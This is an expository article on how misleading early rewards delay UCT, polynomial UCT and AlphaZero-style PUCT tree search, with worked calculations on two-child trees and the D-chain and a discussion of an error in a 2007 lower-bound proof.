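# How Misleading Early Rewards Delay UCT and PUCT Tree Search

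## How tree search decides which branch to try next

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a family of algorithms that choose an action by trying possible continuations one after another and keeping statistics on how they end. Go programs began using it in 2006. Google DeepMind later combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the professional player Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. MCTS is also used outside games, in scheduling, optimisation and planning.

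A search tree usually has far more continuations than a computer can examine, so an MCTS program needs a rule for choosing which one to try next. The two best-known rules, UCT and PUCT, score each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for options the search has seldom tried. This works well on many problems. But when a mediocre reward lies near the start and the best reward lies deep in a branch that looks worse, both rules can take far longer to find the best reward than a search that ignores rewards and works through the tree level by level.

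### The tree and one pass through it

A search tree starts from a root, which stands for the current situation, such as a position on a chessboard. Every other node stands for a situation that some sequence of actions leads to. A node's children are the situations one action later, and its depth is the number of actions between it and the root. A leaf is a node with no children. A branch, or subtree, is a node and everything below it.

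A trajectory is a path down the tree from the root, and it receives a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. In a game, 1 might mean a win and 0 a loss. Most of the theory concerns a single decision maker looking for the leaf with the highest reward. This is simpler than a two-player game, where the opponent picks the moves at every other level.

MCTS grows its tree by repeating the same loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, divides the loop into four phases:

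1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program applies its scoring rule to the children of the current node, moves to the child with the highest score, and repeats this until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
2. Expansion. It adds a new node at that point.
3. Evaluation. It estimates how good the new node is. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game and recorded the result. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero ask a neural network for an estimate instead.
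4. Backup. It passes the result back up the path and updates the visit count and the average reward of each node on it.

The backup step computes the new average as the old average plus (reward − old average) divided by the new count. Suppose a child has 4 visits and an average of 0.5, and a trajectory through it earns a reward of 1. Its count rises to 5 and its average to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. If its parent had 9 visits and an average of 0.4, the parent now has 10 visits and an average of 0.46. Children off the path keep their old counts and averages. Every trajectory has equal weight in an average, so one excellent result among a thousand poor ones barely raises it.

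When time runs out, the program recommends a move at the root. In UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), this is the move with the highest average. The number of passes is often modest. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero ran 800 passes per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

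### Slot machines and UCB1

The scoring rules come from the multi-armed bandit problem, which is simpler and has no tree. A gambler faces several slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payoffs and wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which is best. Each play of a poor machine costs money, but a machine that looks poor after three plays may be a good one that paid out little by chance.

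Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule for this problem called UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). The gambler plays every machine once and from then on always plays the machine with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / s),

where t is the total number of plays so far and s the number of plays of that machine. The square root is the exploration bonus. It shrinks each time the gambler plays the machine and creeps up while the gambler plays others.

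The 2 ln t is chosen so that the score is very likely to be an upper bound on the machine's true mean. If a machine's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each play is a fresh draw from the same fixed distribution, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability that an average of s draws strays far from the true mean. With this bonus, the probability that the true mean lies above the average plus the bonus is at most t⁻⁴, which is one in a hundred million after 100 plays.

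Poor machines therefore stop getting many plays. Let Δ be the gap between the best machine's mean and that of some worse machine. Once the worse machine has had 8 ln n / Δ² plays out of a total of n, its bonus is at most Δ/2, and it can be chosen again only if one of the two machines' averages differs from its true mean by more than its bonus. Auer and colleagues conclude that the expected number of plays of the worse machine is at most 8 ln n / Δ² plus a constant of about 4.3. For a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 total plays, this limit is roughly 9,200 plays. The loss grows with the logarithm of n, and Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no rule can achieve slower growth in general.

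### Three formulas for a tree

Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every node of a search tree as a separate bandit problem, with the node's children as the machines. A child's payoff is the reward of the trajectory that passes through it. On the way down the tree, UCT chooses a child at each node with the UCB1 formula.

Two relatives keep the same structure and change the bonus. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, studied a variant in which the square root of the parent's visit count replaces the logarithm. It goes by the name polynomial UCT here. PUCT is the rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Rosin introduced it in 2011 and Silver and colleagues refined it in 2017, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) recounts. Write X for a child's average reward, n for its visit count and N for the visit count of its parent. The scores are then:

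| Rule | Score of a child |
|---|---|
| UCT | X + √(2 ln N / n) |
| Polynomial UCT | X + √(√N / n) |
| PUCT | X + c_puct · P · √N / (n + 1) |

The prior P is the probability that a policy, usually a neural network, gives to the move before the search has tried it. The constant c_puct scales the bonus. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) mentions 2 and 4 as typical values. Some programs slowly increase it with the visit count. With the settings in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, it starts at 2.5 and reaches only 2.54 after 800 visits.

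The formulas differ most in how quickly a child's bonus grows when its parent's visit count N rises but its own count n does not. If N goes from a thousand to a million, the UCT bonus grows by a factor of 1.4, the polynomial bonus by 5.6 and the PUCT bonus by 32. At small counts, the UCT and polynomial bonuses are similar, and the polynomial bonus is consistently larger only from N = 75 on.

UCT and polynomial UCT give an untried child (n = 0) an infinite bonus, so the search tries every child of a node once before it repeats any. The "+ 1" in PUCT keeps the bonus finite. With c_puct = 2, an untried move with a prior of 1% has a bonus of 0.57 after 800 visits to its parent. If its average starts at zero, it will still be untried at that point as long as some other move keeps averaging 0.6.

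Here is one selection worked out by hand. A parent has N = 1,000 visits and two children. Child A averages 0.80 over 950 visits and child B averages 0.30 over 50. For UCT, 2 ln 1,000 is 13.82. The bonus of A is √(13.82/950) = 0.12, which gives a score of 0.92. The bonus of B is √(13.82/50) = 0.53, which gives 0.83. UCT sends the next trajectory to A. The same numbers in the other formulas, with c_puct = 2, give:

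| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 0.80 + 0.12 = 0.92 | 0.30 + 0.53 = 0.83 | A |
| Polynomial UCT | 0.80 + 0.18 = 0.98 | 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 | B |
| PUCT, priors 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83 | 0.30 + 0.62 = 0.92 | B |
| PUCT, priors 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86 | 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42 | A |

None of these scores depends on what actually lies below B. They would be the same even if the tree's best leaf were there and the 50 trajectories through B had missed it.

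### Regret and first-hit time

There are several ways to measure how well a search does, and they can disagree badly.

Cumulative regret is the total reward lost during the search by not always following the best path. If the best leaf gives a reward of 1 and a trajectory receives 0.9, that trajectory adds 0.1 to the regret. UCB1 is designed to keep this total small, which makes sense for a gambler who pays for every play.

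Simple regret is the reward lost by taking the option the search recommends when it ends instead of the best one. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) proposed it with computer Go in mind. Simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, so there is no reason to avoid bad moves for their own sake during the search. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about planning with a simulator, where only the recommended action has real-world consequences.

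Orseau and Munos base their analysis on the first-hit time, T, which is the number of trajectories (or node visits) before the search first reaches the best node. In a tree with fixed rewards, no search can have evidence for the best leaf before T. The search may take longer to recommend that leaf, since a recommendation based on averages needs many good results to outweigh the earlier results.

These measures can rank the same two searches very differently. Suppose a tree of depth 10 has two actions at each node, so it has 1,024 leaves, and one leaf has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0.9. A late search spends its first billion trajectories on leaves with a reward of 0.9, then finds the best leaf and chooses it every time after that. A cycling search keeps visiting all the leaves in turn. After a trillion trajectories, the late search has a cumulative regret of 100 million, which has stopped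 growing, and the cycling search has a cumulative regret of about 100 billion. The late search is far better by this measure, but the cycling search found the best leaf within its first 1,024 trajectories. If both searches stopped after a million trajectories, the best leaf found so far would have a reward of 1 in the cycling search and 0.9 in the late search.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for bandits with three or more arms, the smaller the cumulative regret a rule guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. Under rules of the UCB1 type, simple regret can fall no faster than a power of the number of plays, whereas playing all arms equally often makes it fall exponentially. This comparison applies to large numbers of plays. With small or moderate budgets, they found that rules designed for low cumulative regret can achieve lower simple regret than equal play.

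### What the 2006 result leaves open

For UCT, Kocsis and Szepesvári set out to show that something close to the UCB1 guarantee carries over to trees. The obstacle is that a child's payoffs do not come from a fixed distribution. As the search learns which moves are good further down, the average reward of trajectories through the child drifts. Their analysis assumes that this drift dies out and that averages still concentrate quickly around their expected values. Under those conditions the expected number of visits to a suboptimal child after n visits to its parent is at most

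16 C² ln n / (Δ/2)² + 2N₀ + π²/3,

where C is a constant that scales the bonus and Δ is again the gap to the best child.

The term N₀ is the number of visits after which the bonus is always at least twice the remaining drift. Just above the leaves there is no drift, so N₀ is 1. For higher nodes, Kocsis and Szepesvári argued by induction, one level at a time, that a suitable C keeps N₀ finite, but they did not calculate how large it gets. Their main theorem states that the probability of recommending the wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of trajectories grows, and that the error in the root's estimated value shrinks like (ln n)/n. N₀ is a constant, so it becomes negligible next to the logarithmic term as n grows, but for any n below 2N₀ the bound exceeds n itself and is therefore uninformative.

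Their experiments did not show a long initial period. On random game trees with two moves per position and depths up to 20, the number of iterations UCT needed to find the right move was roughly the square root of the number of leaves. This is about as fast as alpha-beta, the classical game search that skips branches that cannot affect the result. But the outcome in those trees depends on the sum of random move values along the path, so a good early move makes a good ending more likely.

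The proof also has a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) pointed out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the proof relies on an independence condition that fails inside a tree. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, saying that the claimed fast concentration holds only at the lowest layer. Shah and colleagues repaired the result by changing the algorithm to use a bonus proportional to N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), the form used in polynomial UCT. They proved that this version converges with an error of order n^(−1/2), apart from a remainder due to errors in the leaf estimates. Cömer and colleagues extended the guarantee to actions with random outcomes, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses similar bonuses for risk-aware planning.

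The gap casts doubt on the rate of convergence, but not on the weaker claim that UCT eventually finds the best leaf of a finite tree, because ln N grows without limit and every child therefore eventually gets another visit. The repaired theorems don't establish how soon this happens, because their rates hold only up to constants. In the bound of Cömer and colleagues, the constant depends on, among other things, the number of actions and the difference between the best and second-best.

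A natural baseline for "how soon" is breadth-first search, which visits all nodes at one depth before any deeper node. It ignores rewards, so they can't mislead it, and its worst case is easy to calculate. Orseau and Munos use the example of a binary tree of depth 25, which breadth-first search covers in about 2²⁵, or 34 million, steps. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives AlphaZero's speed in chess as 80,000 positions per second. At that speed, the search would take about seven minutes. But with 30 actions per node, searching even to depth 10 would take more than 200 years, which is why people want a search that learns from rewards. Such a search should at least not do much worse than breadth-first search.

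Coquelin and Munos interpreted the 2006 result as giving a regret of order N₀ + log n and warned that the initial phase "may last very long". They illustrated the warning with a small test tree, the D-chain, where early rewards mislead the search because every step towards the best reward means passing up a good immediate one.

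## How one misleading reward delays a search

The D-chain has a misleading reward at every level, but a single one is enough to cause a long delay. The delay is easiest to calculate at a parent with only two children.

### One parent and two children

Child A gives a reward of α on every visit. Child B leads to a reward of 1, but the first K trajectories through B miss it and receive 0. The rewards are deterministic. The delay is N, the number of visits to the parent before the search sends its (K + 1)th trajectory through B and finds the reward.

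Just before that trajectory, B has an average of 0 and K visits, so its score consists entirely of its bonus. The score of A is α plus a bonus, which makes it at least α. The search chooses B only when B's score is at least as high as A's, so B's bonus must have reached α by then. In UCT this condition is

√(2 ln N / K) ≥ α.

Squaring both sides gives 2 ln N ≥ α²K, so N must be at least exp(α²K/2). In polynomial UCT, the condition √(√N / K) ≥ α gives N ≥ (α²K)². In PUCT, the condition is c√N / (K + 1) ≥ α, where c = c_puct · P and P is the prior of B, so N must be at least (αK/c)². Orseau and Munos use the same inequalities at each level of the D-chain, with a gap of 1/D in place of α.

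With α = 0.5 and c = 1, the formulas give these figures:

| Rule | Parent visits needed | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | exp(α²K/2) | 270,000 | 10⁵⁴ |
| Polynomial UCT | (α²K)² | 625 | 62,500 |
| PUCT | (αK/c)² | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| Strict alternation between A and B | 2K | 200 | 2,000 |

Doubling K squares the number of visits in UCT and quadruples it in polynomial UCT and PUCT. All three figures are lower limits because they leave out the bonus of A. Including it raises the figures for K = 1,000 to about 96,000 for polynomial UCT and 252,500 for PUCT, but makes no visible difference to UCT.

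A weak misleading reward delays the search far less. With α = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the full condition gives about 14,000 visits for UCT, 3,800 for polynomial UCT and 12,000 for PUCT. Even UCT then takes only seven times as long as strict alternation.

Under UCT, the wait for a child's next visit can be exponential in the number of visits it has already had, but no worse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on this wait in *Agent-UCT* for any rewards between 0 and 1, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. For the standard UCT bonus and a parent with two children, the limit implies that each child has more than m visits once the parent has had about 2 · exp(2m + ½), except when m is very small.

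The inequality that explains the delay also explains why UCT works well when early rewards are right. Solving it for K shows that after N visits to the parent, B has had at most about 2 ln N / α² visits. For α = 0.5 and a million visits to the parent, that is 110 visits. Polynomial UCT allows B up to 4,000 visits, PUCT up to 2,000, and strict alternation 500,000. If there is nothing of value below B, UCT has wasted almost no effort. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate becomes exact in a finite tree with fixed rewards and a unique best action at each node, where the number of visits to an inferior child approaches 2 ln n / Δ². Here n is the parent's visit count and Δ is the child's true gap.

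If B's branch holds the best reward, the search recovers quickly once a trajectory reaches it. If every later trajectory through B earns 1, B keeps the higher score from then on, and its average overtakes A's after αK/(1 − α) more visits. With α = 0.5 and K = 1,000, that is another 1,000 visits, so nearly all of the delay comes before a trajectory first reaches that reward.

### From two children to a whole tree

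In a real tree, K depends on how deep the reward lies. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) calculates the effect for an AlphaZero-like search in an infinite binary tree. One child of the root, A, has a reward of α. The best node has a reward of 1 and lies at depth d, below the other child, B.

Until the search finds that node, everything it sees below B has a reward of 0. The prior is uniform, so the bonus always favours the less-visited of two children, and the search fills B's subtree level by level. To reach depth d, it must first visit every shallower node in that subtree, which takes about 2^(d−1) trajectories through B. With c_puct = 2 and a prior of ½ for each child, c is 1, and the PUCT condition gives a first-hit time of

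T ≥ (α · 2^(d−1))².

Breadth-first search reaches the same node in at most 2^(d+1) steps. If breadth-first search needs T* steps, a single misleading reward beside the root is enough to make the AlphaZero-like search need on the order of (αT*)².

For α = 0.5 and a depth of 20, the AlphaZero-like search needs at least 2³⁶ (69 billion) trajectories, while breadth-first search needs at most 2²¹ (2.1 million) steps. At AlphaZero's speed in chess, these limits correspond to ten days and 26 seconds. For the same α, the lower limit for the AlphaZero-like search exceeds the upper limit for breadth-first search only from depth 6 on. On the same tree, √LTS, the paper's new algorithm, needs at most 1 + α times the breadth-first limit.

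The other two rules also have to fill B's subtree level by level, so their conditions apply with the same K. At depth 20, polynomial UCT needs at least 17 billion trajectories, and UCT needs a number of trajectories more than 28,000 digits long.

The selection formula printed in this part of the paper has the parent's visit count in the denominator, where AlphaZero's rule has the child's. This looks like a slip. Under a uniform prior, the printed formula would give both children the same bonus, and the search would never return to B. The derivation uses the child's count, so the discrepancy does not affect the result.

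The result depends on several assumptions, some of them more restrictive than others:

- The prior is uniform. If the policy gave B a prior of 5% instead of 50%, c would fall to 0.1 and the lower limit would be 100 times higher. A policy that favours B would shorten the delay, and one that favours the right moves further down would also reduce K.
- The search backs up averages, and α counts on every pass through A. This suits a problem where the reward stays with every continuation, like points scored early in a game. If the search collected α only on its first visit and 0 after that, A's average would be down to 0.005 after 100 visits and the delay would largely disappear. A search that backed up the maximum instead of the average would not need this assumption, but it would still have α for A and 0 for B.
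- A's subtree never runs out. In a small tree with fixed rewards, a program could avoid visiting the same leaf twice and would eventually exhaust A. Orseau and Munos suggest an infinite tree for the D-chain to rule this out. In a large game, A's subtree is finite but far too big to exhaust.

None of this requires an unusual tree below B. It only has to give no sign of the reward before the search gets there.

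### Why the bonus is too small

In a bandit, the UCB1 score is very likely an upper bound on a machine's true mean. In a tree, it would have to be an upper bound on a node's value, which is the reward of the best leaf below it.

In the two-child example, the value of B is 1. After a million visits to the parent and 100 visits to B, B's UCT score is 0 + √(27.6/100) = 0.53. The score is certain to be below B's value at that point in this example, whereas in a bandit with independent and identically distributed rewards, the probability of a score falling below the true mean is at most 10⁻²⁴.

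Coquelin and Munos attribute the failure to the assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed. The rewards recorded at B are neither, because the search uses earlier rewards to choose which leaves to visit below B. The average at B includes only the leaves visited so far, and the best leaf is not yet among them.

With fixed leaf rewards, the error has an exact form, which both Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues use in their proofs:

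average = value − (total reward lost below the node) / (visits to the node).

Each of the first K trajectories through B loses 1, so their average stays 1 below B's value no matter how large K is. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√K if the parent's visit count stays the same. It is the right size for random errors, which average out over repeated visits. But nothing in this example is random, and the error starts to shrink only once the search has found the reward.

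Zhang and colleagues show that in a fixed finite tree with a unique best action at each node, the total loss below a node eventually grows only logarithmically with its visits, so the loss per visit tends to zero. This can still take a very long time. Li and colleagues note that the constants in their own guarantee can be enormous in deep trees. With one misleading reward, the polynomial bonus that Shah and colleagues used to repair the convergence proof shortens the delay from exponential to quadratic but does not remove it.

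Coquelin and Munos describe UCT as "too optimistic", meaning that it explores too little and can take a very long time to discover good branches that looked bad at first. In the bandit literature, optimism usually means favoring little-known options, so a more optimistic rule has a larger bonus and explores more. Coquelin and Munos use the word in the opposite sense, so they call their own version of UCT, which has much wider bounds, less optimistic.

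### What a visit count leaves out

A visit count also doesn't measure how much of a subtree the search hasn't explored. If rewards are fixed, one visit determines a leaf's value but leaves the value of a branch with a million leaves almost entirely uncertain. Either visit adds 1 to a count. *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2012) calls the 1/√n factor a "crude (under)estimate" of the uncertainty in a node's value and suggests a better estimate based on the node's children and their own uncertainties.

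Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, isolated this problem in a task with no misleading reward, a chain of L steps. At each step, one action ends the attempt with a reward of 0 and the other moves one step further. Only the end of the chain gives a reward of 1. There are L + 1 possible trajectories, so exhaustive search solves the task in about L attempts.

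Both actions at the root return 0 at first, so standard MCTS divides its trajectories equally between them, although one leads to a branch it exhausted on the first visit. The same thing happens at each later step, so only about one trajectory in 2^L reaches the end of a chain of length L. For a chain of 25 steps, that means about 34 million trajectories instead of 26. In the experiments, standard MCTS made progress on a chain of length 10 but did not learn at all on chains of 25, 50 and 100, even with larger budgets.

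Moerland and colleagues then multiplied the bonus by an estimate of how much of the subtree remained unexplored, from 1 for an unvisited subtree to 0 for a fully explored one, and adjusted the backup to match. This version learned the longer chains consistently, which supports their diagnosis.

The modified rule would not solve the problem of a misleading reward. Suppose A is a single leaf, so the rule reduces its bonus to zero. A still has an average of α, and the derivation for two children never used A's bonus. The factor is at most 1, so it can't raise B's bonus, which still takes just as long to reach α.

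### Raising the exploration constant

A larger bonus shortens the delay. Programs often write the UCT bonus as C√(ln N / n), where C = √2 gives the formula used so far. The condition for B becomes N ≥ exp(α²K/C²). With α = 0.5 and K = 1,000, doubling C reduces the lower limit from 10⁵⁴ to about 4 × 10¹³ visits. Doubling C again reduces the delay to about 47,000 visits when A's bonus is included. In PUCT, each doubling of c_puct divides the lower limit by four.

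Rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing C, because the size of the bonus does not depend on the size of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 4, for example, is equivalent to multiplying C by 4. A program that scores games from 0 to 100 and keeps C at √2 searches as if its rewards were between 0 and 1 and C were 0.014. Some programs therefore adjust C automatically to the observed rewards.

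A larger constant also makes UCT return more often to branches that really are bad. The number of visits to an inferior child grows with C². Suppose a node has 30 actions and 29 of them are worse than the best by 0.1. Over a million visits, C = √2 allows those 29 actions up to about 80,000 visits in total. A constant four times as large would allow them 1.28 million, which is more than the total number of visits, so the search would concentrate only weakly on the best action.

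The trade-off is even worse for a deep trap. In the tree of depth 20, c_puct would have to be at least 360, instead of the usual 2 or 4, for the AlphaZero-like search to find the best node within the breadth-first limit of 2²¹ steps. But if the early rewards are correct and A really is better than B by 0.5, PUCT with c_puct = 360 gives B about 392 of 800 trajectories, almost half, compared with about 52 when c_puct = 2. Coquelin and Munos describe an extreme case of the same problem with their wider bounds. If one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones, a search with those bounds still samples both almost equally for a time that is exponential in the depth.

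Experiments confirm that the constant can be too large as well as too small. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (2025) measured average returns in a range of games with 2,500 iterations per search. Under one of its scaling schemes, the return in Othello was −0.17 with a constant of 0.125, 0.86 with a constant of 1 and 0.16 with a constant of 16. In Connect Four, the returns for the same constants were −0.41, 0.73 and 0.20. In chess, the return was at least 0.96 for all constants from 0.125 to 1 and fell to 0.77 at 16.

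The best exploration constant also depends on the budget. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that in experiments on simplifying a large polynomial, small constants worked best with 300 node expansions and larger ones with 10,000. This fits the two-child calculation. If a trap takes 60,000 trajectories to escape, a search of 300 will not escape it with any reasonable constant, so it does better to exploit the rewards it has already found. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) reports that in searches limited to tens or hundreds of evaluations, compressed rewards let the exploration bonus dominate, so all nodes looked about equally promising and the trees grew wide and flat.

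The best constants found by tuning are often below the theoretical value. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) gives √2 as the theoretical value of C and finds that smaller values improve play. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) got its best results from the standard AlphaZero search with constants of 0 and 0.1, in mazes that differed from the training mazes.

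These experiments measure average performance on particular problems, and a small constant can do well on average while making the delay much longer on the occasional problem with a misleading reward. For example, if the misleading reward is 0.5 and another branch needs only 10 visits before its reward appears, UCT finds that reward after about 60 trajectories with C = √2 but needs more than 10¹² with C = 0.3.

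## How the delay grows with depth: the D-chain

A single misleading reward makes polynomial UCT and PUCT take roughly the square of the time that breadth-first search takes. In the D-chain, every step towards the best reward has a misleading reward beside it, so a delay at one node lengthens the delay at the node above.

### The chain and its rewards

The D-chain is a binary tree of depth D. One path runs from the root, v₀, through v₁ and so on down to v_D, which has a reward of 1. Each node on the path before v_D has two actions. One leads to the next node on the path, and the other leads to a side branch where every leaf has the same reward. The side branch at v_(d−1) gives a reward of 1 − d/D. For D = 5, the side branches from the root down give 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

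Until the search reaches v_D, each step along the path lowers the best available reward by 1/D. For D = 20, the difference at any one node is only 0.05, which would hardly delay a search by itself. But the search has to pass through v₁₉ twice before it finds v₂₀, and each extra visit to v₁₉ requires extra visits to v₁₈, and so on up to the root.

Coquelin and Munos assume that a search tries the side branch first whenever it reaches a new node on the path. The first trajectory to reach v_(D−1) therefore takes the side branch and receives 0, and the second reaches v_D.

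### The inequality at one level

Let m_d be the number of trajectories through v_d up to and including the first one that reaches v_D. Then m_D = 1, m_(D−1) = 2, and m₀ is the first-hit time T.

Consider the moment when that successful trajectory is at v_(d−1). The side branch there has an average of exactly 1 − d/D. All earlier trajectories through v_d ended in side branches further down, which give at most 1 − (d+1)/D. The average of v_d is therefore at least 1/D lower than that of the side branch, and its bonus has to make up the difference. In polynomial UCT this requires

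√(√m_(d−1) / m_d) ≥ 1/D,

and raising both sides to the fourth power gives m_(d−1) ≥ m_d² / D⁴. These are the two-child conditions again, with 1/D as the misleading reward's advantage and m_d in place of K:

| Rule | Minimum visits to v_(d−1), given m_d visits to v_d |
|---|---|
| UCT | exp(m_d / 2D²) |
| Polynomial UCT | m_d² / D⁴ |
| PUCT | (m_d / cD)² |

As before, c stands for c_puct · P. (The scores actually use the counts just before the successful trajectory, which are one lower. In PUCT the "+ 1" in the formula takes care of this, in polynomial UCT the side branch's own bonus more than makes up for it, and in UCT the effect is negligible.)

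The growth is easiest to see if we multiply all rewards by D. The side branches then give D − 1, D − 2, …, 0, and v_D gives D. The difference at each node is 1 instead of 1/D, and the polynomial recursion becomes m_(d−1) ≥ m_d². Starting from m_(D−1) = 2, the counts going up the path are at least 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A chain of depth 5 therefore needs at least 65,536 trajectories, and one of depth 6 needs at least 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. In general, T is at least 2^(2^(D−1)), which is doubly exponential in the depth. PUCT with c = 1 has the same recursion.

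However, this is equivalent to dividing the exploration constant by D, which makes the bonus much smaller than in the standard rules. With rewards between 0 and 1, the division by D⁴ reappears and the argument requires another step.

### The slip in the 2007 proof

For rewards between 0 and 1, Coquelin and Munos applied the polynomial recursion repeatedly from the root down:

T ≥ m₁² / D⁴ ≥ m₂⁴ / D^(4(1+2)) ≥ m₃⁸ / D^(4(1+2+3)) ≥ …

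The first two steps are correct, but the third has the wrong exponent on D. Since m₂ ≥ m₃² / D⁴, we have m₂⁴ ≥ m₃⁸ / D¹⁶. Together with the D¹² already in the denominator, this gives D²⁸, so the exponent should be 4(1+2+4) instead of 4(1+2+3). Each substitution raises the new D⁴ to the current power of m, so the terms in the sum double as that power doubles.

The two sums give very different lower bounds on T after many levels. With the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + …, the denominator at the end of the chain is D^(2D(D−1)), which is tiny compared with the numerator, 2^(2^(D−1)). For D = 20 the quotient is 10^156,837, the figure Coquelin and Munos give. With the correct sum, 1 + 2 + 4 + …, the denominator is D^(4(2^(D−1) − 1)). For D = 20 the quotient is then a decimal point followed by about 2.6 million zeros, and because it is smaller than 1, it is a true but useless lower bound on T.

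The recursion squares m_d and divides by D⁴, so it gives a smaller number than m_d whenever m_d is below D⁴, which is 160,000 for D = 20. Values that start from 2 therefore shrink at every step instead of growing. The UCT recursion has the same problem, because exp(2 / 2D²) is barely above 1. The error was already in the first version of the paper, which Coquelin and Munos published as a research report in March 2007.

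### Doubling first, then squaring

Orseau and Munos repaired the proof in May 2024. The missing step is a second, weaker inequality that already works for small counts.

At v_(d−1), the side branch has a higher average than v_d until the search finds v_D. If both have had the same number of visits, their bonuses are equal and the search takes the side branch. It can therefore choose v_d only when the side branch has had more visits. It follows that

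m_(d−1) ≥ 2 m_d,

and the counts going up the path are at least 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This holds for all three rules, provided that PUCT has a uniform prior.

Doubling continues until the counts are large enough for the other recursion to take over. In polynomial UCT this happens at 2D⁴. Dividing the counts by D⁴ makes the next phase easy to follow: the quotient is then at least 2, and it squares at each remaining level. If k is the number of levels needed for doubling, the result is

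T ≥ D⁴ · 2^(2^(D−k)), with k = 4 log₂ D + 1, rounded up.

Orseau and Munos write this growth as 2^(2^(D − O(log D))), where O(log D) is a number of levels that grows only in proportion to the logarithm of D. They extended the argument to AlphaGo's rule and its descendants, including AlphaZero. For PUCT, squaring replaces doubling once the count reaches 2(cD)², so k is only 2 log₂(cD) + 1, rounded up. For UCT, once doubling has brought the counts to a few times 2D² ln D, each further level adds an exponential instead of a squaring, and the bound becomes a tower e^(e^(…)) whose height is proportional to D.

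Multiplying the polynomial bonus by a constant C replaces D by CD in the recursion. This adds doubling levels, but the growth is still doubly exponential if C is fixed. The repaired convergence proof of Shah and colleagues uses the same form of bonus with constants adjusted for each level of the tree, so the figures for a constant of 1 do not carry over directly to the algorithm it analyzes.

Every trajectory before the first hit earns at most 1 − 1/D, so it has regret of at least 1/D. Dividing a lower bound on T by D therefore gives a lower bound on cumulative regret, the measure both papers use for their results.

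### How long the search really takes

For the 2007 example, with D = 20, the repaired proof gives a modest lower limit of 1.7 million trajectories, because the limit doubles at 19 of the 20 levels and is squared at only one. Breadth-first search visits at most 2.1 million nodes in the same tree, so at this depth the proof does not show that polynomial UCT is slower.

The actual delay is much longer, because the recursion underestimates it in two ways. It gives v_d the highest possible average, although the lower-reward side branches further down reduce that average. It also leaves out the side branch's own bonus. Both effects can be included because the chain is deterministic. The calculation starts at the bottom, finds the smallest number of visits to each node at which the search returns to the path, computes the resulting average, and moves up a level.

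For polynomial UCT and D = 20, the counts going up from v₁₉ are 2, 4, 8, 17, 39, 95, 245, 682 and 2,100. At first, each count is about double the previous one. By the fourteenth level, the count is 44 times the previous one, and from the sixteenth level on, the recursion m_d² / D⁴ is almost exact. The first-hit time at the root is about 10^189. The 2007 figure of 10^156,837 is therefore much too high, but the delay is still far longer than any computer could run.

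The same calculation for the other rules, with c_puct = 2 and a uniform prior for PUCT, gives these first-hit times:

| Rule | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 150 | about 10^(10^75) | nine exponentials on top of 10^153 |
| Polynomial UCT | 144 | 400,000 | about 10^189 |
| PUCT | 148 | 10¹² | about 10^2,940 |
| Breadth-first search, at most | 63 | 2,047 | 2.1 million |

All three rules need about 150 trajectories at depth 5, so a test on a short chain would barely distinguish them. At depth 10, polynomial UCT is slow but feasible, PUCT would need five months at AlphaZero's speed in chess, and UCT would never finish. When Painter and colleagues ran UCT on the 10-chain, it kept recommending the side branch at the root, which gives a reward of 0.9.

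The figure for UCT at depth 10 also shows that the towers in the earlier statements are too high. Coquelin and Munos give D − 1 nested exponentials, and Painter and colleagues restate this as D. But a tower of five, e^(e^(e^(e^e))), is already larger than 10^(10^75). The early levels of the chain only double the counts, or slightly more, so they add no exponentials. Orseau and Munos claim only that the tower's height is proportional to D.

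### Checking the examples from 2024

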